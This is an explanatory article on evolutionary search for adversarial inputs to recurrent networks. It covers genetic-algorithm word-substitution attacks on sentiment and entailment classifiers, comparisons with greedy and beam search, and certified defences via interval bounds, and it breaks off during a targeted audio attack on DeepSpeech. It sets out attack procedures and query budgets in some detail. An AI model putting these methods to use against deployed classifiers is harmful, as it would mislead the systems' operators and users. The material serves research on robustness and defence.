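# Evolving inputs that fool recurrent networks, and whether generative models are harder to fool

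## Sequence models, what they learn, and how evolutionary search works

An adversarial input is one edited or built to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. For example, changing a few words in a negative film review can make a network that had labelled it correctly label it positive, although any reader would still call it negative. Evolutionary search is one of the simpler ways to find such inputs, and it needs only the network's outputs. It maintains a set of candidates, runs each through the network, keeps those that came closest to the desired error, and varies them at random.

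Researchers have used evolutionary search to find inputs that fool recurrent neural networks, which process sequences such as sentences or speech. Some of these networks assign a sequence to one of a few classes, while others produce a new sequence, and fooling each kind is a different problem. What a network has learned may also affect how easily it is fooled. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) suggested that a model of inputs and outputs together might be harder to fool than an ordinary classifier, because it would assign a low probability to a bizarre input.

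### From tokens to a label or a text

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one token at a time. A token is whatever unit the designer has chosen to cut the text into: Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, give the example of "Baby needs a new pair of shoes", which is seven words or thirty characters. The network looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, and at step t combines the embedding xₜ with a second vector, hₜ₋₁, left over from the step before:

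hₜ = φ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here W and U are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and φ is a fixed function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The result, hₜ, is the hidden state, a vector that holds everything the network retains of the first t tokens. The weights are the same at every step, so the network needs no more parameters for a long document than for a short one. Each hidden state depends on the previous one, so an edit to the third token can alter every hidden state from the third onwards.

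The best-known type of recurrent network is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. In addition to the hidden state, it has a vector called the memory cell. At each step it computes "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old cell to keep, how much new content to write, and how much of the cell to pass on as the hidden state. When the gate that controls how much to keep stays near 1, the cell can retain information from early in a document until much later in the document.

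In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) built a classifier by averaging the hidden states over the whole document, which worked better in their preliminary trials than taking the last one. They computed one score per label from the average, then used a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The probabilities therefore sum to 1, for example 0.8 for "negative" and 0.2 for "positive".

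A generator applies the softmax over the whole vocabulary at every step, which gives the probability of each possible next token. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the training with the word "machine", where the network reads m, a, c, h, i, n and has to predict a, c, h, i, n, e. To produce text, the generator draws a token from the distribution, takes it as the next input, and repeats.

Multiplying the stepwise probabilities gives the probability of a whole string:

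p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer strings get lower values, and a model will assign *War and Peace* a far lower probability than *The Little Prince*. To compare texts of different lengths, people use perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity is 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty, and it equals the vocabulary size when the model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

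### Three senses of "generative"

Write x for the input and y for the output. Then p(y|x) is the probability of the output given the input, p(x) is the probability of the input itself, whatever the output, and p(x,y) is the probability of the two together. One identity ties them:

log p(x,y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

A discriminative model learns only p(y|x). Training raises log p(y|x) on labelled examples, and the objective does not include log p(x), so the network is not rewarded for telling a film review from a string of random words. The softmax outputs probabilities that sum to 1 in either case. A joint model, which learns p(x, y), includes both terms in its objective.

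The log joint probability also splits into log p(y) + log p(x|y), which is the form a generative classifier uses. Yogatama and colleagues built one by training an LSTM to predict each word of a document from the preceding words and a vector representing the label. To classify a document, they computed p(x|y)p(y) for every label and picked the label with the highest value, estimating p(y) from how often each label occurred in the training data. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (2025) describes the same method, in which the classifier picks the label that gives the LSTM the lowest loss when regenerating the input.

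On all six full datasets that Yogatama and colleagues tried, the discriminative LSTM was 1.4 to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the better of their two generative LSTMs. With only a few examples per class, the generative models were usually more accurate.

A generative classifier contains p(x), the sum of p(x|y)p(y) over the labels, but its answer depends only on the relative sizes of the terms in that sum. For example, if a string of gibberish has probability 10⁻⁴⁰ under "positive" and 10⁻⁴⁴ under "negative", and the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives "positive" a probability of 99.99%, even though p(x) is tiny. The low p(x) helps only if somebody checks it separately and acts on it, for instance with a likelihood filter that rejects inputs below some threshold.

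People also call a network generative if it generates output such as text. The usual design for translation or summarisation is the encoder-decoder, in which one network encodes the source sentence into hidden states and another generates the output token by token, conditioned on those states and the tokens generated so far. The product of its stepwise probabilities is p(y|x) for the whole output sentence, and it does not model p(x). By the definitions above, an encoder-decoder is a discriminative model that outputs sentences, and the 2014 suggestion gives no reason to expect it to resist attack better than a classifier does.

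A language model, by contrast, assigns a probability to the entire string. Zhang and colleagues give the example of speech recognition, where "to recognize speech" and "to wreck a nice beach" sound much alike and a language model can be used to reject the second as implausible. When a model continues a prompt x with y, it assigns a probability to each token in turn, first in the prompt and then in the continuation. The log-probabilities of the prompt's tokens sum to log p(x), and those of the continuation's tokens sum to log p(y|x). A language model that generates text from a prompt is therefore a joint model of the prompt and continuation together, although an ordinary user sees only the continuation.

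### What an attacker has to work with

An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Gradients are most of what an attack on images requires. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the network's error: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓc), where c is the cost function used in training. If ε is small enough, the picture looks the same to a person.

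Words are discrete, so "dull" cannot be changed slightly in the direction of "excellent". In their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) identify two difficulties: it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and one cannot take a gradient with respect to a discrete input.

Gradients can still partly guide the choice of words, because word embeddings are continuous even though words are not. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) took gradients with respect to the embeddings in an LSTM that classifies film reviews. They replaced a word with whichever of 10,000 dictionary words had an embedding closest to the direction the gradient indicated, and repeated this with other words until the label changed. This always worked on their training reviews, with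 an average of about nine words changed out of 71. But the procedure does nothing to preserve meaning or grammar, and one altered review reads "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night."

All of this requires the network's weights. An attacker who can only send inputs to someone else's system doesn't have them and has to use a black-box attack. The attacker can train a substitute network and try the inputs that fool it on the real system. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) object that this takes substantial resources and assumes that the results will carry over. Without a substitute, the attack depends on what the system returns.

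In the score-based case the attacker sees the probability of each label. That is a good deal of information. If swapping one word moves "negative" from 0.80 to 0.71, the verdict has not changed but the attacker has learned that the swap helped, and can build on it. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, assumed this kind of access when they applied a genetic algorithm to text. In the label-only case the system answers "negative" before the swap and "negative" after it, and the attacker has learned almost nothing. (Much of the literature calls the two cases soft-label and hard-label, as *HQA-Attack* (2024) does.)

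Maheshwary and colleagues dealt with the flat signal by first finding a crude attack that worked, then refining it. They replaced words with random synonyms, up to 30% of the text, until the label flipped, and then restored as many original words as they could without losing the flip. They then ran a genetic algorithm to make the text as similar as possible to the original while keeping the label wrong. The attacker can measure small differences in similarity without querying the system, so the system's label is needed only as a pass-or-fail check. *TextHacker* (2022) criticises earlier label-only attacks for using the returned labels only as such a check, and also draws on the history of past attempts.

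Whether scores are available depends on the service. In 2020, Maheshwary and colleagues thought it unrealistic to assume that they are. For a generator, the corresponding distinction is between seeing the probabilities of the output tokens and seeing only the finished text.

### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary algorithms differ in their details, but most of those that people have used against neural networks go through the same five steps.

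1. Initialise: make a first set of candidates, by random edits to a real input or from pure noise.
2. Score: run every candidate through the network and compute its fitness, for example the probability of the wrong label.
3. Select: draw pairs of parents from the set, favouring the fitter candidates. A common rule makes the chance of being drawn proportional to fitness, so that a candidate at 0.4 becomes a parent twice as often as one at 0.2.
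4. Cross over: build each child from two parents, for example by taking the word at each position from one or the other at random.
5. Mutate: make a further small random change to the children, and return to step 2 with the new set. The loop stops when a candidate succeeds or the budget runs out.

Crossover combines parts of two parent candidates. Suppose the original sentence is "the plot was dull and the acting weak". One parent has "boring" for "dull", the other has "feeble" for "weak", and each swap has slightly lowered the probability of "negative". A child may inherit both swaps and lower the probability further, but the effects don't always add up, since the network's response to one word depends on the others. Some algorithms leave crossover out and rely on mutation alone. Many versions also copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, so that the best fitness never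 falls.

The loop only compares candidates' scores and never computes a gradient, so it works on discrete tokens and on systems whose internals are hidden. But it can take many queries. With 100 candidates over 50 generations, finding a single adversarial input can require 5,000 calls to the network.

If an evolutionary search finds an input that fools the network, the network is vulnerable, and anyone can check this by running the input again. A search may find nothing because no such input exists, but also because the fitness function gave too little guidance, the permitted edits were too narrow or the search budget was too small. A report that an evolutionary attack failed on one kind of model is therefore weaker evidence than a report that one succeeded.

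### What counts as fooling a network

The term "adversarial example" covers two different kinds of input. One kind, the perturbed input, starts from a real one. Belinkov and Glass give the standard formulation, which is to find the x′ closest to x that the network labels differently. The formula omits the condition that the correct label must stay the same, which matters a great deal for text. If an attacker changes "dull" to "brilliant" in a review, the network should change its answer. Attackers therefore restrict themselves to synonyms or similar edits, and careful ones ask people to read the results.

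A fooling input is built from scratch and is meaningless to people. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images that looked like static or abstract patterns, which convolutional rather than recurrent classifiers labelled as digits or everyday objects with confidence above 99%. A check on p(x) should catch a fooling input more easily than a perturbed input, which is a real sentence with small changes.

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds when the network gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds when it gives the wrong label the attacker chose. With only two labels, these criteria are equivalent.

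A generator does not choose from a short list of answers as a classifier does. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word outputs, and many of them may be acceptable translations of the same sentence. If an attack counts as successful whenever the output changes, replacing "big" with "large" in the source may succeed by swapping one good translation for another. If the generator samples its tokens randomly, the output can change even when the source is not edited. Success by this measure is easy to achieve, and it is weak evidence that the model was fooled unless someone also measures how much worse the output has become.

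A stricter test is whether an attack can control specific words. Belinkov and Glass mention attacks on sequence-to-sequence models that aim to add specific words to the output, remove them or replace them with others. The strictest test is whether an attack can produce an exact sentence. Papernot and colleagues formulated this generally for recurrent networks with sequence outputs, as finding the smallest change to the input x that brings the output within some tolerance Δ of a target sequence y′ the attacker has fixed in advance. If Δ is zero, the output must match the target exactly, while a larger Δ allows near misses.

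The choice of test also determines what the search can use as fitness. An attacker who sees token probabilities can score each candidate x by log p(y′|x), which rises gradually, long before the generator produces the target sentence y′. An attacker who sees only the finished text needs a cruder measure, such as the number of word changes needed to turn the output into the target.

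## A genetic algorithm that flips an LSTM's sentiment label

In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the LSTM labelled it negative with a probability of 78%. Their genetic algorithm replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The LSTM then labelled the review positive, with a probability of about 60%.

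The attack is score-based and does not need the network's weights.

### Replacing one word

Most of the work happens in a subroutine called Perturb, which takes a text and returns a copy with one word replaced.

1. Choose a word at random. A word's chance of selection is proportional to its number of close neighbours in a table of word embeddings, so words with many near-synonyms come up more often. Common articles and prepositions are off limits.
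2. Find the eight nearest words in the table and discard any at a distance greater than 0.5. Ordinary embeddings put words close together if they occur in similar contexts, which can make "good" a neighbour of "bad". Alzantot and colleagues therefore used counter-fitted embeddings, which pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The table belongs to the attacker and need not match the one inside the network.
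3. Score the remaining words with a language model, according to how well they fit the surrounding text, and keep the best four.
4. Try each of the four in the text, query the network, and keep the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

Perturb picks the position of the change at random but not the new word, so it is much more directed than the random mutation in a textbook genetic algorithm.

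The algorithm first calls Perturb 60 times on the original text to produce 60 candidates. A candidate's fitness is the LSTM's probability for the target label. Each new generation consists of the fittest candidate, unchanged, and 59 children produced by fitness-proportional selection, word-by-word crossover and a call to Perturb. The search stops when the fittest candidate gets the target label, or after 20 generations. An attack on a review also counts as a failure if it changes more than 20% of the words.

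### One generation by hand

Suppose a forty-word review ends with "the plot was dull, the acting weak and the ending silly", and the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.06. The example below uses invented scores and four candidates instead of 60.

| Candidate | Substitution | Probability of "positive" | Chance of selection in one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | plot → storyline | 0.10 | 10% |
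| B | dull → boring | 0.20 | 20% |
| C | weak → feeble | 0.30 | 30% |
| D | silly → daft | 0.40 | 40% |

The four scores happen to add up to 1, so each score is also that candidate's chance of selection. D is the fittest, but its score of 0.40 is not enough to change the label, so the algorithm creates another generation. It keeps D unchanged, which leaves three places to fill.

For each place, the algorithm draws two parents, one at a time. D is drawn at least once with probability 1 − 0.6² = 64%, and A with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so even the worst candidate can pass on its substitution. Suppose the draws give C and D, which happens 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 24% of the time.

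C and D differ in two positions. The child gets "weak" or "feeble", and "silly" or "daft", each with equal chance. A quarter of such children have both substitutions, half have one, and a quarter are the original text. Suppose this child has both and scores 0.47. If the gains had added up, it would have scored 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.34 = 0.64.

Perturb then picks "dull" in the child. Four substitutes pass the filters, and the network gives 0.49 with "boring", 0.53 with "tedious", 0.46 with "dreary" and 0.48 with "drab". Perturb keeps "tedious". The algorithm fills the other two places in the new generation the same way, scores the generation, finds a candidate above 0.5, and stops. That candidate differs from the original text in three of its forty words.

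### How much of the space the search sees

A text with W editable words and T substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, because each word can stay the same or change in T ways (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). With 20 editable words and eight substitutes each, that is 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 385,000 years. For full reviews, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) counted a median of 10³¹ possible texts each, using a slightly modified version of the same substitution rules.

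The genetic algorithm tests very few of these. Perturb makes up to four queries, so the first population takes up to 60 × 4 = 240. Each generation then takes 60 queries to score the candidates and up to 59 × 4 = 236 to mutate the children. Over 20 generations, this totals at most 240 + 20 × 296 = 6,160 queries, or about 5,000 if the attacker reuses the scores from Perturb. In the 20-word example, the algorithm therefore tests about one text in every 2 × 10¹⁵.

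### The results, and the networks behind them

The sentiment LSTM had 128 units and averaged its outputs over all the words before choosing a label. It correctly labelled 90% of test reviews from IMDB, a film website. Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 reviews that it had labelled correctly, each limited to 100 words. The attack flipped the label on 97% of them, changing 14.7% of the words on average, or about 15 words in a 100-word review. A successful attack took 43.5 seconds on average. A baseline that applied Perturb greedily to a single text, with no population or crossover, flipped only 52% of the labels while changing 19% of the words.

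The other success rate that people quote from this work is 70%, on textual entailment, the task of classifying whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Of the two figures, only the 97% is for a recurrent network. The entailment network summed the word embeddings of each sentence and passed the two sums through feed-forward layers, so it ignored word order. Maheshwary and colleagues list the 70% under InferSent in a comparison table, but the original paper describes a different network.

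Short texts explain much of the lower rate. The attacker could change only the hypothesis, and no more than 25% of its words. Hypotheses averaged nine words, so at that length the attacker could change at most two.

To check that the altered reviews still read as negative or positive, Alzantot and colleagues had 20 volunteers label 100 of them. The volunteers' labels matched the original 92.3% of the time. The volunteers also rated how much the altered reviews differed from the originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which is close to the middle of the scale, so Alzantot and colleagues seem generous in calling the reviews "perceptibly quite similar".

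### Three later variants

In the original attack, the filters alone protect the quality of the text, and fitness takes no account of it. Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, gave every candidate three scores instead of one:

- the change in the network's output probability, as an absolute value;
- the overlap with the original, position by position (two four-word sentences that agree in two positions score 2/(4 + 4 − 2) = 1/3);
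- the similarity in meaning, which they measured by comparing the vectors that InferSent computes for the two texts.

Mathai and colleagues compared candidates on each score separately instead of adding the scores up. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A candidate with scores (0.5, 0.8, 0.9) dominates one with (0.4, 0.7, 0.9), but neither dominates (0.6, 0.5, 0.7), which moves the network further but is less faithful to the original text. NSGA-2, a standard selection algorithm for such comparisons, favours candidates that no other candidate dominates and breaks ties with a measure of crowding. At the end, they picked one text from the survivors using a formula that rewards both kinds of similarity and penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability.

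They attacked three LSTMs, one that took characters as input, one that took words and one that took both. The most successful version of the attack also put typing errors into half of its candidates. On average it fooled the networks on 65.67% of single sentences from film reviews and 36.45% of IMDB reviews. DeepWordBug, an earlier attack that misspells important words, had success rates of 43.93% and 18.1%. Without typing errors, the best rate against the word-level LSTM on IMDB was 23.6%. The comparison with 97% is rough because the networks and reviews differed, but one would expect a lower rate when candidates are also selected for closeness to the original.

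Mathai and colleagues surveyed 34 people, and 94% gave the altered text and its original the same label. In their abstract, they describe this as people being unable to tell the two texts apart, a stronger claim that they did not test.

The label-only attack of Maheshwary and colleagues flips the label with random word changes, restores original words, and then runs a genetic algorithm. The algorithm's fitness function is a similarity score from a separate sentence-encoding network. The researchers ran it with 30 candidates for up to 100 generations. The attack cut an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.2% while changing 2.9% of the words.

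They also removed parts of the attack to see what each contributed, using BERT as the target. (BERT is a transformer, a network that processes all the words of a text in parallel and has no recurrent state.) On IMDB, the random flip alone left 20.1% of the words changed. The simple step of restoring words accounted for most of the reduction, bringing this down to 6.0%, and adding the genetic algorithm roughly halved that to 3.1%.

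The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues did better than the score-based original despite having less information, but it could choose among 50 synonyms for each word, while Alzantot and colleagues allowed at most four after filtering. Maheshwary and colleagues' reviews were also about twice as long, which lowers the percentage of words changed for the same number of edits. These results therefore don't show whether the attack did better because of its search or because of the looser limits on edits.

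GAversary, the most recent of the three variants, changes how the algorithm proposes words. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) tested it on networks that were already several years old. To replace "jumped" in "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", GAversary removes the word, estimates an embedding for the gap from up to four words on either side, and takes the words whose embeddings are nearest to that estimate. As in Perturb, it keeps the candidate that moves the network furthest towards the wrong label. It doesn't limit how far the text may drift in meaning or part of speech.

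They compared it with two other attacks. BAE uses BERT to propose words that fit the context, and A2T uses gradients to decide which words to replace. These are the results for an LSTM on single-sentence film reviews, where its accuracy was 77.9% before any attack:

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 38.6% | 11.4% | 14 |
| BAE | 25.0% | 11.8% | 57 |
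| GAversary | 7.0% | 20.4% | 89 |

On news articles with four possible topics, GAversary reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 91.6% to 62.1%, while BAE reduced it to 73.5%. BERT was more robust than the LSTM on both datasets, with accuracy under attack of 19.5% on film reviews and 73.2% on news.

GAversary did best on accuracy in all of these comparisons, but it changed nearly twice as many words, and some of its edits were plainly bad. It replaced "the" with "per" several times, although its rules should have excluded such words, and the attacks generally swapped place names for other place names. Singh and colleagues also give inconsistent population sizes, 60 in the text and 20 in a table. Even with 20, applying five mutations to each member of the first population should take at least 100 queries, more than the reported average of 89. BAE and A2T search different sets of edits from GAversary,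 so the result does not show that the genetic algorithm caused the advantage.

### Whether evolution earns its cost

To find out, one has to keep the permitted edits fixed and change only the search. Yoo and colleagues did this for several search methods, using three ways of generating substitutes. Greedy search tries every permitted substitution at every position, keeps the single best text, and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the best eight. Another greedy method, which needs less computation, first ranks the words by how much the network's output changes when each one is deleted, then goes through them once in that order. Particle swarm optimisation, like the genetic algorithm, keeps a population of texts, but it combines each text with its own best earlier version and with the best text so far in the whole population.

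Against LSTMs, with substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, the results were as follows:

| Search method | Yelp reviews: success | Yelp reviews: queries | Short film reviews: success | Short film reviews: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 49.1% | 181 | 36.2% | 27 |
| Greedy, all positions | 53.0% | 682 | 38.4% | 29 |
| Beam search, eight texts | 53.5% | 4,516 | 38.6% | 127 |
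| Genetic algorithm | 51.3% | 5,212 | 39.0% | 375 |
| Particle swarm | 54.9% | 17,647 | 39.0% | 1,592 |

On Yelp, the genetic algorithm did worse than plain greedy search and used more than seven times as many queries. Across all 15 combinations of network, dataset and substitution rule, it beat beam search only once, with 39.0% against 38.6% in the table, a difference of about two reviews in 500. Particle swarm had the highest success rates overall, but it averaged only 1.2 percentage points above beam search and used about six times as many queries.

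The attack's success depends far more on the permitted edits than on the search method. With the same genetic algorithm and LSTM on Yelp, success rose from 51.3% to 78.5% when Yoo and colleagues took substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, and to 98.3% when they used HowNet, a similar resource. Changing the search method changes success by at most six percentage points in the table.

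*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared the genetic algorithm with the search in TextFooler, a popular greedy attack, on BERT and under the same constraints. The genetic algorithm succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's search, and 12.0% compared with 10.6% under tighter constraints. It used 42 times as many queries under the loose constraints and over 160 times as many under the tight ones. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because TextFooler ranks the words and goes through them once, which is the weakest kind of greedy search in the table above. Evolution beats a single pass but usually loses to a search that keeps reconsidering every position.

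Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, went further and tried picking words and substitutes at random, keeping any change that helped. Against BERT on short film reviews, with no constraints beyond a list of 50 neighbouring words, this random method succeeded 98.7% of the time with an average of 16 queries. The genetic algorithm succeeded 99.6% of the time but needed 2,579 queries. It changed only 10.3% of the words, though, compared with 37.5% for the random method. Greedy search changed slightly fewer, 9.2%, with less than half as many queries as the genetic algorithm (1,112).

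Under strict constraints, nearly every method did about equally badly, at around 20%. Berger and colleagues found that this was because the methods had hardly anything to search. When a substitute must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, the average word in the embedding table has 0.72 permitted substitutes. Among words that have any, the average is 2.63. They conclude that the usual tests can't be used to tell good searches from bad ones, because they are too easy without constraints and too restrictive with them.

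This changes how to interpret the original comparison, 97% against 52%. The baseline was weak, since it applied Perturb greedily to one text and chose positions at random. Beating it shows only that the population helped relative to that method. The experiment established that the LSTM was easy to fool, but not that fooling it requires evolution. The case for a genetic algorithm may be stronger in the label-only setting, where there are no scores for ranking words, but the ablation by Maheshwary and colleagues compares evolution with no further search, not with a greedy or beam search for similarity.

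### Whether the meaning survives

Morris and colleagues thought earlier surveys had asked readers the wrong question, because people may call two texts "similar" when they differ by only a few words, even if those words matter. They instead asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the minimum score. Texts that the genetic attack produced against an LSTM on IMDB averaged 2.70, and TextFooler's averaged 3.28.

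This does not contradict the 92.3% from the original study, because a hostile review can lose much of its meaning and still be hostile, and a sentiment classifier only has to detect the hostility. The low rating undermines the claim that these attacks make small, meaning-preserving edits, but the LSTM is still wrong to label a hostile review positive.

The objection is more serious for entailment, because the answer can depend on one noun. In an example from Maheshwary and colleagues, the premise is that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the hypothesis is that 90 minutes of travel could take us to larger ski resorts. Their attack changes "ski" to "skating" in the hypothesis. BERT's answer changes from "entailment" to "neutral", which counts as a success for the attack. But "neutral" looks like the right answer, because a premise about ski resorts does not entail anything about skating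 resorts.

Small differences in meaning between near-synonyms can also add up to a large one. Jia and colleagues considered giving the same embedding to all words linked by a chain of neighbours. Out of 50,000 words, 19,122 fell into one group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The original attack could replace the same word more than once, each time with a neighbour of the current word, so it could move some way along such a chain.

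Grammar is another complaint, but a less convincing one. Morris and colleagues ran an automatic grammar checker and found that 32% of the genetic attack's texts had more errors than their originals. But when people made the substitutions, in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), 34.7% of the texts gained errors by the same kind of count. Automatic checkers also miss many errors. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), which covers several later attacks, readers reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while the checker found errors in 17.7%. The same readers reported errors more often in texts they believed to be original than in those they believed a computer had altered, so a grammatical error is a weak sign that a text was altered.

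Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the edits preserved meaning, and added the grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. They concluded that language models of the time were fairly robust to synonym substitution when the synonyms were good enough.

That conclusion is based on BERT, and LSTMs seem to be more fragile. Using fairly strict, though not identical, similarity thresholds, Yoo and colleagues found that the genetic algorithm still fooled an LSTM on 51.3% of Yelp reviews, compared with 37.6% for BERT. The rates were 39.0% and 21.8% on short film reviews. A stricter standard for synonyms would therefore probably lower the 97% considerably, but is unlikely to bring it near zero.

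### Defending against every substitution at once

To defend against the attack, Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered texts to the training set and trained a new LSTM from scratch. It learned to label those texts almost perfectly but was no harder to attack on new reviews. A typical review has 10³¹ possible versions, so 1,000 examples cover very few of them. Other attempts had mixed results. Maheshwary and colleagues report a 15% rise in BERT's accuracy under attack after similar training, while Morris and colleagues found no significant change.

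Jia and colleagues instead trained networks for which they could prove that no combination of permitted substitutions changes the label. Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range. Suppose a word has two permitted substitutes, and the first coordinates of the three words' embeddings are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Whichever word the attacker picks, that coordinate is in the range [0.2, 0.5]. If the next layer computes 2a − b, with a in [0.2, 0.5] and b in [−0.1, 0.3], the result must be between 2(0.2) − 0.3 = 0.1 and 2(0.5) + 0.1 = 1.1.

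An LSTM also multiplies numbers together when its gates act on the memory cell. The largest and smallest values of a product are always among the four products of the endpoints, so the range can be calculated for this step too. The final result is a range for the network's score. If the whole range is on the correct side of the threshold, the label is correct for every permitted text, without testing each one. During training, Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary error and the upper bound on the worst-case error, which favours weights that keep the ranges narrow.

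They then ran the genetic algorithm, with 60 candidates and 40 generations, against LSTMs that they had trained in three ways on IMDB:

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Accuracy guaranteed by the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| With randomly altered texts added | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| With interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true worst-case accuracy is somewhere between the two columns, because the attack can miss texts that would fool the network and the bounds can be wider than necessary. For the LSTM trained with random alterations, it could be anywhere from 0 to 33%. For the LSTM trained with bounds, a perfect attacker could lower accuracy by at most 1.7 points more than the genetic algorithm did, so the algorithm came close to the worst case.

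Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the same reviews, and making it robust lowered its clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. However, computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

The guarantee covers only the substitutions on the list, not inserted words, paraphrases or sentences that an attacker evolves from scratch. It also depends on the quality of the list, because a certified network gives the same answer for every permitted substitute. If a substitute changes the correct label, as "skating" arguably did, the network will get that text wrong.

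Each step of computation can also make the ranges a little looser, and an LSTM takes one step per word, which may be why its guaranteed accuracy of 63.0% was well below the convolutional network's 74.2%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers and are too loose to use on BERT. The method it proposes certified 76.45% on IMDB.

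## A genetic algorithm that changes what a speech recogniser transcribes

A film-review classifier has only two possible answers, but an attacker who wants a speech recogniser to output a particular sentence has to get every character right. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm to attack DeepSpeech, a recurrent network that Baidu designed and Mozilla released as open-source software. They added noise to recordings so that DeepSpeech would transcribe a phrase they had picked, while a listener would still hear the original words.

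Audio is easier to attack than text in one respect. A recording is a list of numbers, here 16,000 per second, and the attacker can change each one slightly instead of having to find synonyms.

### How DeepSpeech scores a transcript

DeepSpeech takes a spectrogram as input, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. The spectrogram passes through convolutional layers and then a pair of LSTMs, one running forwards through the recording and one backwards. For each 20-millisecond frame, the network outputs a probability for every letter, the space, and a blank symbol, ε.

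The simplest decoder turns the frames into text by taking the most probable symbol in each one, merging adjacent repeats, and then deleting the blanks. For example, "aabεεb" becomes "abb", because the blanks keep the two b's from merging.

Many sequences of symbols, called alignments, produce the same text. The probability of a phrase p given the recording x is the sum over all of them:

Pr(p|x) = Σ Pr(π|x), over every alignment π that decodes to p

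The probability of one alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, one per frame. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is the negative logarithm of the sum of these probabilities over all alignments that produce the target transcript. It lets designers train a recogniser without marking where each letter occurs in the recording. Taori and colleagues used it as their fitness function.

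Suppose a recording has three frames, the network currently transcribes it as "go", and the attacker wants "no". The probabilities here are invented:

| Frame | g | n | o | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Five alignments decode to "no": nno (0.006), noo (0.036), nεo (0.018), εno (0.003) and noε (0.084). Their probabilities add up to 0.147, which gives a CTC loss of 1.92. If a little noise moves 0.1 of probability from "g" to "n" in the first frame, the sum rises to 0.219 and the loss falls to 1.52.

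The transcript is still "go", since "g" leads "n" by 0.6 to 0.3. If the search used only the transcript, it would count one wrong letter both before and after the noise, so the change would not improve the score. The CTC loss shows that the noise helped. A real five-second recording has 250 frames, and a ten-character phrase with no double letters has about 4 × 10²⁹ alignments, but a standard dynamic-programming method sums their probabilities without listing them.

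Taori and colleagues made their attack easier by changing how DeepSpeech decodes. It normally uses a beam search that tracks 500 candidate alignments, which they acknowledge makes it more robust. They replaced this with the simple decoder described above, but an outside attacker could not make that change.

### Mutation with momentum, then estimated gradients

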